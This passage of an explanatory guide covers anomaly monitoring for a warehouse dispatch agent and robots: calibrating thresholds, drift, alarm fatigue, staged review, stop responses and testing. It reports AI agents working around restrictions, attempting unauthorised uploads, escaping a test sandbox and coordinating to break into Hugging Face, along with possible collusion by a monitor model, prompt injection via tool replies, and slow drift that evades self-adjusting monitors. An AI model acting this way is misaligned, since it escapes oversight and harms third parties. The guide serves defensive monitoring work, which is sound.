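With *n* normal runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1). The dispatch agent needs a target false-alarm rate of 0.05% for a precision of about one half, which requires at least 1,999 normal runs. With exactly 1,999, the threshold is the highest score among them.

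Calibration data is risky to use without review. One session in 2,000 is bad, so a random set of 1,999 has a 63% chance of containing at least one bad session. If a bad session has the highest score in the set, that score becomes the threshold, and the monitor won't raise an alarm for any session that scores lower. Someone should read the 20 or so highest-scoring sessions before using the set.

### What the guarantee covers

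The guarantee is that a new normal run raises a false alarm with probability at most α, averaged over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. The rate for the builder's actual set can be higher than α. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) explains that the share of normal cases below the threshold follows a beta distribution with parameters *k* and *n* + 1 − *k*. The false-alarm rate is the remaining share, and it varies more when the calibration set is smaller, as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) also notes.

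| Normal runs | Target | 90% range of the actual rate | False alarms a day at the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 | 1% | 0.18–2.4% | 18–236 |
| 999 | 1% | 0.54–1.6% | 54–157 |
| 9,999 | 1% | 0.84–1.2% | 84–117 |

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) calls 1,000 calibration cases sufficient for most purposes, but that is too few for a monitor with a very low target false-alarm rate.

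A builder can ask for more certainty at the price of more data. For 95% confidence that this one threshold keeps the false-alarm rate below α, Gao gives a minimum number of independent normal cases:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

A threshold needs at least 59 cases to qualify for a 5% false-alarm target, 299 for 1% and 5,990 for 0.05%. In one of Gao's tests, only 23 were available. No threshold qualified even for a 10% target, so the monitor had a false-alarm rate of zero only because it never raised an alarm.

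The guarantee limits false alarms but not misses, so even a useless detector that gives random scores would meet its false-alarm target. The guarantee also doesn't cover successful but unfamiliar behaviour, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out about STAC, the detector that compares a robot's successive plans.

The builder can also control precision directly with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Hennhöfer and colleagues describe. It limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms to a chosen level α. The procedure sorts the p-values of *m* sessions, finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th smallest p-value is at most *i*α/*m*, and flags the *i* sessions with the smallest p-values. For 10,000 sessions and an α of one half, flagging five sessions requires all five p-values to be at most 5 × 0.5/10,000 = 0.025%, which requires at least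 3,999 calibration runs. The procedure needs the whole batch, so it suits a nightly review. Versions that decide session by session are more cautious and detect less.

### Dependent data

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the runs carries no information. Scores taken a tenth of a second apart break this assumption. The usual solution is to calibrate on whole runs. The robot-arm monitor in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) takes the highest score in each normal run and sets the threshold from these maxima, so α limits the share of normal runs with any false alarm. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) similarly calibrates on independent trajectories, because its monitor checks the robot many times during each one.

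Conformal calibration can also set a threshold that varies during a run, as in FAIL-Detect. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) first averages the scores of some calibration runs at each time step. It then measures how far each remaining run deviates from this average and uses the largest deviations to set the threshold.

Whole runs can still depend on each other. If a robot trip takes two minutes, the warehouse fleet makes 1,999 trips in less than two hours. Those trips would all have the same temperature, floor and order mix, so they would carry much less information than 1,999 trips spread over several weeks.

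### Why normal behaviour raises alarms

False alarms that come from an unlucky calibration set are spread over all kinds of work. Most other causes leave a pattern.

| Cause | Warehouse example | Pattern in the alarms | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but legitimate task | The yearly stock count | All come from one kind of task | A separate baseline for that task |
| New software | After an update, the agent queries stock twice | They begin on the day of the update | Recalibration on sessions from the new version |
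| Worn parts | Old tyres raise one robot's wheel current | One robot's scores rise over weeks | Repair, or recalibration if the wear is harmless |
| Changed surroundings | New lamps alter the camera images | Many robots, in one area | Recalibration on runs from that area |
| Sensor fault | A loose connector on a force sensor | One sensor disagrees with the others | Repair, and no weight for that sensor until then |

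A persistence rule reduces false alarms from short disturbances by raising an alarm only if the score stays above the threshold for a set time, such as the 300 milliseconds in Willibald and Lee's crate experiment. For example, a rule that requires 10 high scores in a row, at 10 scores a second, ignores a floor joint that produces high scores for half a second, but it delays every real alarm by 0.9 seconds. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels another 1.35 metres in that time. This delay is acceptable for a worn bearing but not for a collision. The rule can also miss a fault that comes and goes, such as a connector that fails for 0.3 seconds at a time. Counting these short episodes over an hour would reveal the fault.

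A threshold can meet its overall false-alarm target and still produce far too many false alarms on one task. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 daily sessions handle returned goods, and 40 of those exceed the threshold, along with 60 of the other sessions. The overall false-alarm rate is 1%, as planned, but the rate for returns is 40%. Gao found a similar concentration in a test with a 5% false-alarm limit. One monitor raised false alarms on 2.7% of normal cases overall but on 14.3% in one group of tasks, though both figures are based on only two false alarms.

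Giving returns their own threshold fixes this but requires more calibration data. A 1% target needs at least 99 normal returns, which the warehouse collects in a day. A 0.05% target needs at least 1,999, which takes 20 days. The yearly stock count will never provide enough data, so it is more practical to enter the count in the monitor in advance and have a supervisor watch those sessions.

### Drift and recalibration

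With drift, the calibration runs no longer represent the new ones. In another of Gao's tests, an agent received a malicious instruction in a tool's reply, and monitors had to predict whether the agent would obey. Gao used 100 normal cases to set the thresholds for a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. On new cases, the rates were 18.7% to 20%. For the monitor with the 18.7% rate, chance alone would produce a rate that high less than 0.2% of the time, so the new cases probably differed from the calibration ones.

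In a robot experiment in *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025), a threshold based on 70 normal observations flagged most observations in changed surroundings. The researchers suspected this was because the sample was too small for such complex image data, and lowered the intended alarm rate in normal conditions from 35% to 20%.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) tested thresholds for agents' tool calls on sets of tools not used in calibration. With separate thresholds for different fields of a call, the method stayed within its 2% risk budget in all 24 combinations of model and tool set. But when attackers stopped using the exact wording the detector looked for, a fixed threshold let violations rise to 4.8% on average and 60% in the worst case. After recalibration, violations stayed at or below 0.06%.

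If only the mix of work has changed, the builder may be able to reuse the old calibration sessions. Suppose large orders made up 10% of those sessions but make up 40% during the December rush. Weighted conformal calibration gives each large-order session a weight of 4 and every other session a weight of 2/3, so that the old data match the new mix. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that this requires overlap between old and new conditions. If the agent starts using a tool that appears in no calibration session, reweighting cannot correct for it.

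The monitor can also test whether recalibration is due. One method that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe starts with the number 1 and multiplies it, after each new run, by a factor that depends on the run's p-value:

*M* = ε*p*₁^(ε−1) × ε*p*₂^(ε−1) × … × ε*p*ₙ^(ε−1)

With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.04 multiplies the total by 2.5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged and a p-value of 1 halves it. Six consecutive runs with *p* = 0.04 raise the total from 1 to 244, while ordinary p-values make it shrink over time. If nothing has changed, the probability that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, provided that each p-value remains valid given the earlier ones. P-values from one fixed calibration set don't strictly meet this condition. A long normal period can also shrink the total so far that a later change takes a long time to detect, so some versions repeatedly reset the total.

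Such a signal shows that something has changed but not whether the change is harmless. A record of software updates, repairs and new shelving helps to determine that. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, a guide from Amazon's cloud company, AWS, recommends viewing anomalies alongside deployment events. It advises collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent's first baseline, then updating the baseline weekly while developers are still changing the agent and monthly or less often once it is stable. The guide gives no measurements to support these intervals. For the warehouse, recalibrating after each known change seems more important than keeping to a fixed schedule.

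### When the baseline learns bad behaviour

Automatic baseline updates save work, but they can make bad behaviour count as normal, as with the agent that read a few extra addresses in every session. Axelsson lists this as a weakness of anomaly detection because an attacker can exploit it.

Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, works out the effect for a common kind of self-adjusting threshold. After each score, the threshold *q* changes by

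η(*e* − α)

where *e* is 1 if the score raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't, α is the target alarm rate and η sets how fast the threshold adapts. Each alarm raises the threshold and each quiet score lowers it slightly. As long as the threshold stays within some fixed range, the long-run alarm rate therefore settles at α, whatever the scores mean.

Suppose the dispatch agent's monitor uses α = 1% and η = 0.5, so it raises about 100 alarms a day. The agent then starts reading more customer addresses than it needs, which permanently raises every session's score by 10 points. Atarmla shows that such a step causes a fixed number of extra alarms, equal to its height divided by η, here 20. After that, the monitor returns to about 100 alarms a day, even though the agent is still reading the addresses. If the score instead rises by the same amount over 10 days, the 20 extra alarms arrive at two a day,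 and hardly anyone would notice 102 alarms instead of 100.

Atarmla's simulations matched these formulas. With a target alarm rate of 10%, a sudden rise of four standard deviations temporarily pushed the rate to 26%, but a slow rise to eight standard deviations never pushed it above 14%. A steady alarm rate is therefore not evidence that a self-adjusting monitor still works.

Even a better detector can't always tell a slow fault from a harmless change. Suppose the monitor has to accept harmless changes in wheel current of up to 0.1 amps a week in either direction. If a failing bearing adds 0.2 amps a week while a harmless change subtracts 0.1, the readings rise by 0.1 amps a week, which could also happen without a fault. Atarmla proves that in this worst case, a monitor with a limited false-alarm rate can't reliably detect faults that grow at up to twice the tolerated speed. Telling the two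 apart requires other information, such as a microphone recording or a technician's inspection.

The warehouse can still make automatic updates safer. It can keep the first baseline and compare each new one with it, so that 10 small weekly changes show up as one large change that somebody has to explain. Before a new baseline goes live, the warehouse should check that it still raises alarms on recordings of past incidents. The updates should not change certain limits, such as the maximum wheel current and the list of closed walkways.

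Each threshold update should leave out only the sessions that a reviewer has confirmed as bad. Leaving out every session that raised an alarm also removes the most unusual normal sessions. With a 1% false-alarm target, the next threshold would then raise false alarms on about 2% of normal sessions, and the one after that on about 3%.

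## Reviewing alarms and acting on them in time

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the dispatch agent's detector raises about 105 alarms a day, and fewer than five are real. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more bad sessions. The warehouse can instead put a slower, more careful check between the detector and the supervisors.

### Filtering alarms in stages

In staged review, a detector that uses little compute scores every session. A second detector that uses more compute, often a language model that reads the whole trace, checks only the flagged sessions, and people review the ones it also flags. At the rates in the LumiMAS tests, reading 105 flagged sessions takes at most 0.7 million tokens a day, compared with up to 66 million for all 10,000 sessions.

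Suppose the second stage keeps 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones:

| | Bad sessions | Normal sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 5 | 9,995 | |
| After the first stage | 4.75 | 100 | 4.5% |
| After the second stage | 4.3 | 5 | 46% |

The supervisors now get about nine alarms a day, and nearly half are real. Overall detection falls to 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, but a single strict threshold with the same five false alarms a day detected only 70% of bad sessions. This advantage depends on the second stage using information that the first one lacks, such as the text of a customer's note. If the second stage only applied a stricter test to the same counts, it would work like a higher threshold.

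Whether staged review is worthwhile depends on the cost of a miss. At $5 per false alarm and $400 per miss, staged review costs about $315 a day plus the model's fees, compared with $390 for the best single threshold. If a miss costs $4,000, staged review costs $2,925, while having supervisors read all 105 alarms costs $1,500. Lowering the first threshold can't fix this, because the second stage would still discard one bad session in ten. When misses are this expensive, the second stage should keep every alarm in the queue and put the alarms most likely to be real first.

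I would trust the 5% assumption least. A builder may have measured it on ordinary sessions, but the second stage receives the strangest 1%. If that stage keeps 20% of the false alarms instead of 5%, the supervisors get 24 alarms a day at 18% precision.

The discarded alarms are also worth sampling, because about one in 200 is real, compared with one in 2,000 among all sessions. A supervisor who reads 20 discarded alarms a day will find a real one about every 10 days, which gives the builder some warning if the second stage gets worse.

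### Three monitors in use

According to Google Cloud, its Agent Anomaly Detection has three layers. Statistical checks and small machine-learning models first pick out unusual sessions. A language model then reads those sessions and explains its verdict, and a third layer examines individual tool calls.

Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes a user who asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time, so that the agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The calls may produce no errors and break no explicit rule. The first layer of Google's system flags their number and repetition, and the second classifies them as someone copying the catalogue. The resulting alarm is rated critical, with a probability of 95%, and recommends limiting or blocking the tool for that user.

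That probability is the system's own estimate, and Google Cloud's overview gives no detection or false-alarm rate to compare it with. The warehouse's yearly stock count could legitimately produce the same pattern of calls. The overview also describes the analysis as "near real-time" but doesn't give the delay.

The service, which is in private preview, also covers only agents that run on Google's own platform, use the Python version of its development kit and keep their logs in the United States. The customer has to switch it on for each agent. Agents that don't qualify never appear in the list of monitored agents. A company with 12 agents might therefore see only eight of them, all without alarms, and forget about the other four.

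The data company Snowflake has built a two-stage monitor for its own agents. A small model screens each trace, and a larger one examines the flagged traces with added context, such as the user's role and permissions. The system removes access keys and user identities from the traces. Each stage returns a decision with evidence, a short reason and a confidence score.

Snowflake reports that the monitor processes about 18,000 traces a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, which is at most 36. It doesn't report how many of those are real. Two trials give a little more information:

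- In about 6,000 sessions from security testers, the monitor found risky activity by every participant but raised no alerts once it had taken their authorised work into account. This suggests that context can remove many false alarms. It says little about detection, because Snowflake doesn't report any truly bad sessions in this group.
- In about 12,000 traces from engineers, it flagged three people. One case was real: an agent had terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two engineers were writing software whose behaviour looked like someone mapping a network.

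Three cases, one of them real, are too few to estimate precision. Snowflake also had three language models read every trace, including those the monitor had passed, and sent the traces they disagreed on to people. That would reveal some misses, but if all three models made the same mistake, no person would see the trace.

In March 2026 OpenAI said that it was using a powerful model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to monitor 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents, including tool calls and written reasoning. The other 0.1% came mainly from custom or local set-ups. The company said that the more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. The monitor had found agents working around restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet, but no sabotage. It had also flagged every case that employees had reported independently, though this is a fairly weak test because employees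 can report only what they notice.

A model that reviews a copy of itself may share its blind spots, or might even cover for it. OpenAI reduces this risk by running several monitors on each trace, including older models. Uneven coverage turned out to be a bigger weakness. OpenAI later explained that this kind of monitoring had focused on internal coding, with less attention to research workloads such as training and evaluation.

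### What frequent false alarms do to people

*Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites studies in which 80–99% of hospital alarms were false or clinically insignificant. The one-stage dispatch monitor, with 95.5% false alarms, would fall within that range. Hospital staff respond by silencing alarms, switching them off or reacting slowly, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

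*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* measured how often intensive-care nurses responded effectively to alarms, which meant checking the type of alarm, interpreting the signs, and then dealing with the cause or telling a doctor. Only 42% of alarms got such a response. A manual on handling alarms raised the share from 39% to 47%.

The review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, one nurse admitted to silencing an alarm without checking it if it kept sounding for a patient who had been there for days. Another recalled a patient whose blood pressure suddenly dropped while a colleague had her back turned. Someone had silenced the alarm, so the staff noticed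 too late. The patient survived but recovered less well than hoped.

Fatigue also seems to increase with the share of alarms that need no action. In *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, the average fatigue score was 27.6 among nurses for whom this share was below 30%, and 35.4 among those for whom it was above 70%. The study compared nurses at one point in time, so other differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

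I wouldn't transfer these percentages to a warehouse. An alarm on a ward is a noise that interrupts other work, while a supervisor may see only a new line on a screen. But a real alarm is useless in either place unless someone checks it properly:

share of bad sessions caught = detection rate × share of real alarms checked properly

Suppose tired supervisors properly check 60% of the 105 daily alarms, real and false alike. They catch 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% of bad sessions. With staged review, they catch the same 57% by properly checking two thirds of their nine alarms, which seems easier. A monitor with a lower detection rate can therefore catch more bad sessions in practice.

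Supervisors can also stop reviewing repeated alarms about problems they already understand. If robot 31 loses its position on the same worn patch of floor twice a day, they will have to dismiss about 700 alarms a year. Repairing the floor costs less than handling those alarms. Until then, the monitor can group them into one open case. Muted alarms should switch back on after a set time, and the screen should show how many are muted so that the next shift doesn't mistake silence for normal operation.

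### How much monitoring a task needs

Reviewing every task equally would waste most of the effort. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report by authors from companies, universities and non-profit groups, warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. It bases the amount of monitoring on three factors:

- stakes, meaning how serious the consequences of a failure could be;
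- reversibility, meaning how easily someone can correct the failure afterwards;
- affordances, meaning what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering things between sessions.

Applied to the warehouse, the factors might lead to these choices:

| Task | Stakes | Reversible? | Affordances | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a shift summary | Low | Yes | One fixed tool | Log it, read a sample |
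| Reserve stock | Moderate | Usually | Fixed tools | Automatic check afterwards |
| Email customers about delays | High, because of personal data | No | Free text, access to addresses | Check before sending |
| Send a robot down a shared aisle | High, because of people | Not after a collision | Free choice of route | Check before the command, plus a scanner on the robot |

Partnership on AI gives scheduling as an example of a low-stakes task. That is reasonable for an agent that arranges meetings, but the dispatch agent schedules heavy machines that move among people. The builder should therefore rate each task by its possible consequences at the site.

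The framework has no formula for combining the factors. I would go by the worst one, at least at first. An email to one customer may have low stakes, but nobody can unsend it, so it is worth the small effort of checking it beforehand. An agent that keeps memory between sessions also needs a different kind of check, because a wrong bay number it stores on Monday can misdirect robots all week, even if each session looks normal.

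### Choosing a response

Builders usually have more ways to respond to a detected failure than the two Partnership on AI describes, which are halting the agent and referring the case to a person.

| Response | Warehouse case | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Wheel current is slightly high all day | Almost nothing |
| Ask | The agent chooses a passage it has never used | A minute of a supervisor's time |
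| Slow | The camera and scanner disagree about an obstacle | Some seconds per trip |
| Pause | The agent is about to email 300 customers | The emails go out late |
| Stop | A person is in the robot's path | A late tote, perhaps a blocked aisle |
| Undo | The agent reserved 200 units instead of 20 | Someone has to redo correct work |

The cost rule for raising an alarm also works for choosing a response, provided the response would prevent the harm completely. The cost of an unnecessary response then replaces the cost of a false alarm. Suppose the expected harm from a bad session is $400. Pausing one session costs $2, so it is worthwhile if the probability that the session is bad is above 0.5%. Stopping the whole fleet costs $2,000, so the probability must be above 83%. In the earlier example, the camera, force and trace scores together gave a probability of 9%, which justifies pausing the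 session but not stopping the fleet. If the possible harm is an injury that the company values at $1 million, the threshold for stopping the fleet falls to 0.2%.

For each kind of alarm, the warehouse should write down in advance the automatic response, the person who decides what happens next, and what the system does if that person doesn't answer.

Reversing an action often doesn't undo all of its effects. For example, releasing 180 wrongly reserved units restores the stock figure, but other sessions may already have read the wrong figure and told customers that the item had sold out. To find those sessions, the supervisor needs a log of which ones read the stock record between the error and its correction.

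### Checking before or after an action

Checking an action before it happens can prevent harm. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has an auto-review mode in which a second model examines tool calls before they run if they need elevated permissions. OpenAI says the mode then blocks risky calls or asks the user to confirm them.

A check made after an action has more evidence, such as the load and wheel-current readings that exposed the missing tote, but it can only limit the damage. Help Net Security explains that an application using Google's monitor can set its own limits for severity and probability and block further tool calls when an alarm exceeds them, but the earlier calls have already run. If the catalogue in the inventory example held 5,000 items, an agent making one call a second would finish in 50 seconds, so a verdict after one minute would be too late to protect any of it.

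Checking every call before it runs is slow. A six-second dispatch session with seven calls would last 27 seconds if each check took three seconds. But perhaps only 300 of the day's 70,000 calls do something irreversible, such as deleting a record or emailing a customer. Checking only those would add 15 minutes of waiting a day, spread over many sessions. The fixed rules for robot commands take milliseconds, so the gateway can apply them to every command.

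If the checking model stops responding, the gateway should hold the irreversible calls and let the others through, with a note in the log. A supervisor asked to approve all 300 calls probably won't read the last email carefully after approving 299 harmless ones.

### How far a robot travels before it stops

For a moving robot, the response also has to overcome momentum. The distance from the start of a dangerous event to standstill is

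*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*)

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before braking begins and *a* the braking deceleration. Suppose robot 12 is moving at 1.5 metres a second, its detector needs 0.4 seconds, and it brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared:

*d* = 1.5 × 0.4 + 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.60 + 0.75 = 1.35 m

A person who steps out one metre ahead is therefore still in danger, even if the detector works perfectly. The delay must include everything that happens before the brakes engage. The robot travels another 0.75 metres if the alarm goes through a server that takes half a second to respond, and another 7.5 metres if a supervisor needs five seconds to press a button.

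Speed has a large effect because the braking distance grows with its square:

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.19 m | 0.49 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.33 m | 0.73 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 1.35 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.80 m | 1.33 m | 2.13 m |

Slowing a robot down is a good response to weak evidence. Halving its speed from 1.5 metres a second reduces the stopping distance by almost two thirds, and a false alarm adds at most 40 seconds to a 60-metre trip.

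Floor and load matter as well. On a wet patch that halves the braking force, robot 12 needs 2.1 metres. Stronger brakes can't always make up for this, because a tall load tips forward when

*a* > *g* × *b* / *h*

where *g* is gravity, *b* is the distance from the load's centre of gravity to its front edge and *h* is the height of that centre. For a stack of totes with *b* = 0.15 metres and *h* = 0.6 metres, the limit is about 2.5 metres per second squared. If the robot brakes at 3, it stops sooner but may drop the totes on the person it was trying to avoid.

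### When stopping is dangerous

A stationary machine isn't necessarily a safe one. The machine-safety standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three kinds of stop: cutting the power at once, braking under control and then cutting the power, and braking under control with the power still on. The right choice depends on what the machine is doing:

- A drone that cuts its motors falls. It has to hover, return or land, and hovering works only until the battery runs low.
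- A robot arm with a vacuum gripper can drop its crate when the power goes. It should put the crate down first, unless the arm's own movement is the danger.
- A robot that has pinned someone against a shelf keeps up the pressure if it freezes. It needs to back away or release its drive.
- A robot that stops in front of a fire door blocks it. If all 40 stop at once during a fire alarm, they may obstruct the aisles that people need in order to leave.

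Sudden stops can also cause collisions between robots. If robot 31 is following robot 12, both at 1.5 metres a second, and starts braking 0.4 seconds after it at the same rate, the gap between them shrinks by 0.6 metres, so robots driving half a metre apart would collide.

Stopping a software agent partway through a task can cause a similar problem. Suppose the monitor stops a session after the agent has reserved stock but before it has created the order. The stock then stays reserved with no matching order. It is usually better to let the agent finish the current transaction and block the next one. If the transaction itself is harmful, such as an upload of customer data, the monitor should stop it partway, and someone can repair the records afterwards.

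The builder has to define a safe state for each situation, such as "lower the load, move to the nearest lay-by and wait". The robot should be able to reach this state without the dispatch agent or the network, since either may be the reason for the alarm.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

A working detector and a fast stop are no help if the person who receives the alarm decides to let the activity continue. This happened at OpenAI in 2026. The company was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws. Some of them got out of their isolated test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes several earlier signs:

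| Date | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued in June |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity, and responders traced it to an evaluation and the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
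| 5 July | After a shared software store failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI took the store offline and rebuilt it with new restrictions; security evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The security tool raised an alarm about unusual account activity | On 20 July OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the evaluations |

The June alarm came two weeks before the break-in, and the responders correctly identified its source, so it would count as a successful detection by the usual measures. OpenAI doesn't explain why the staff let the evaluation continue. One plausible reason is that they expected some suspicious activity, because the agents' task was to attack software.

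Two groups had come across the message board by the end of June, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of its existence and significance. A shared case record that opened with every alarm about the software store could have helped, because the responders on 5 July would have found the reports from May and June in it.

OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further, since an earlier response might still have failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* gives the same sequence of signs. Both articles rely on OpenAI's report, so they don't confirm it independently. Axios adds that the agents could read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including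 credentials for the security tool's sensors, which matters to anyone designing a monitor.

Reviewers could see the size of the problem only by looking across many agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and read its records directly. Someone reading a single trace could see one agent leave a note in a shared folder, which might look harmless, but not how many others were reading and answering.

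A monitor can look for this by counting how many sessions write to and read from the same place. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, so a fixed rule could have raised an alarm at the first exchange between them. The warehouse needs a baseline instead, because its dispatch sessions legitimately share a stock database. A folder that 300 sessions suddenly start using would still stand out.

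According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected a break-in by correlating several signals in its security records, which a language model sorts to separate real signals from everyday noise. The company then used language-model agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The disclosure doesn't report how long the attackers were active before the first alarm. The attack spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

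Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the logs because they contained real attack commands. It switched to an open model on its own computers and advises others to have one ready. In staged review, if the warehouse's second stage is a commercial model, safety filters might also block the very session in which someone attacks the dispatch agent. The monitor should therefore send any blocked session straight to a supervisor.

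After the incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring of written reasoning to training and evaluation. It aims to have the system notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity, and the most severe alarms page someone at any hour. OpenAI now expects teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the responders on 27 June would have needed proof that the activity was harmless to let the evaluation continue.

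OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also tested auto-review on recorded sessions from the incident, and says the mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI produced both results itself by looking back at a known case. It gives no false-alarm rate for either, so outsiders cannot tell how many harmless experiments the new rule would interrupt.

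Two half-hour limits may suit an attack that develops over days, but they are too long for the warehouse's data leak, because most of the customer list could leak in that hour. For a leak like this, the monitor should pause the session as soon as the alarm goes off and let a supervisor restart it.

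## Testing whether the monitor works

To find out whether a monitor works, the builder has to try it on events whose answers she already knows. For the warehouse, the test would run in this order:

1. List the events that the monitor must catch, with a deadline for each.
2. Collect normal runs, including unusual ones such as the yearly stock count.
3. Prepare injected faults and recordings of past incidents.
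4. Fix the threshold, and only then run the detector on the faults.
5. Run the whole monitor silently beside live operation.
6. Repeat the test after each change to the agent, the robots or the monitor.

### Events, normal runs and faults

The event list comes first because it is tempting, later on, to define an event as whatever the detector happened to find. Part of the warehouse's list might look like this:

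| Event | Starts when | Alarm due | Test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing film round an axle | The wheel current rises | Within 30 seconds | Film on a test robot in a closed bay |
| Robot sent down an unchecked aisle | The agent issues the command | Before the robot moves | A recorded session with two calls swapped |
| Customer records leave the company | The first record leaves | Within 2 minutes | Invented records sent to a test server |
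| Robot loses its position | The estimate is 15 cm off | Within 5 seconds | A recorded trip with a growing position error |

The normal runs used for testing have to come from different days than those used for training and calibration. If the builder shuffles overlapping two-second windows and splits them at random, a test window can share 95% of its data with a training window, so the detector can pass by recognising data it has already seen. Dispatch sessions that differ only in the order number cause a similar problem. Published benchmarks contain near-copies too, such as the two essentially duplicate series that Wu and Keogh (2020) found in a Yahoo collection (*Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*). When the builder makes a faulty trace by editing a normal one, both should go on the same side of the split.

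Fault injection means deliberately causing a known fault in a machine or adding one to a recording. Editing a recording is cheaper and safer, but the result can be unrealistic. If the builder adds 2 amps to robot 12's wheel current and leaves the other signals alone, the recording won't show the slower wheel and warmer motor that real packing film would also cause. A detector that compares several signals might pick up this mismatch, which a real fault wouldn't produce, so the test could overstate how well the detector works.

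Wu and Keogh made their anomalies more plausible by using real data. Their force readings came from a person who walked almost normally on the right foot and weakly on the left. In a recording of the right foot, they replaced one step with a left step. Nine out of ten volunteers could find the swapped step by eye, so the task was hard but possible. The warehouse could take 20 seconds of driving data from a robot with a worn bearing and insert it into a normal trip with the same load, speed and aisle.

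Faults should also come in several sizes. If every injected fault adds 4 amps, a fixed current limit may catch them all, and the test can't show whether a neural network is any better. With faults of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 amps, the builder can see where detection begins to fail.

Replaying a real recording of a past incident tests detection but not the response, because the recorded robots can't react to an alarm. An incident that influenced the detector's design also counts as training data. For the dispatch agent, the builder can also set up a copy with an imitation stock database and no robots, then hide an instruction in an order note that the copy will read. If the copy ignores the instruction, the lack of an alarm doesn't count as a miss, because there was no bad session to detect.

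### Fixing the threshold first

Researchers often break the fourth rule. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) write in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* that, with existing methods, researchers set the threshold after looking at the test data or use the one that gives the best score.

Suppose the calibration runs give a threshold of 8.0, and the detector then catches 51 of 60 injected faults. The builder notices that a threshold of 7.2 would have caught 57. She may have good reasons to adopt 7.2, but 57 out of 60 is not a fair estimate of its detection rate, because she would have chosen the threshold using those same faults. She needs to test it on new faults and count the false alarms again. It is therefore sensible to hold back a third of the faults until the design is final.

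### Measures that match the job

A supervisor deals with events and alarms, so the test should count those instead of time steps.

| Measure | How to count it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection per event | Events with an alarm before the deadline, divided by all events | 54 of 60, or 90% |
| False alarms per hour | Separate alarms during normal operation, divided by the hours | 30 in 9,600 robot-hours, or one every 320 |
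| False alarms per session | Normal sessions with an alarm, divided by all normal sessions | 0.3%, or 30 a day |
| Detection delay | Time from the start of the event to the alarm | Half within 1.1 seconds, nine tenths within 9 |
| Precision at the real base rate | The formula from the section on thresholds | 13% |

Several alarms during one event count as one detection. An alarm that was already on when the event began shouldn't count, because otherwise a monitor that is always in alarm would appear to detect every event. The combined monitor that Ozbek and colleagues examined was almost always in alarm.

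An average delay can mislead because it leaves out missed faults. Suppose detector A catches 30 of 60 faults after one second each and misses the rest. Detector B catches the same 30 just as quickly and the other 30 after 20 seconds. B's average delay is 10.5 seconds and A's is one second, though B is better. The share of faults caught before the deadline avoids this problem because it includes missed faults in the total.

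The 13% precision in the last row is calculated using the warehouse's base rate. If half of the sessions in the test set were bad, the same detector would have a precision of 99.7%.

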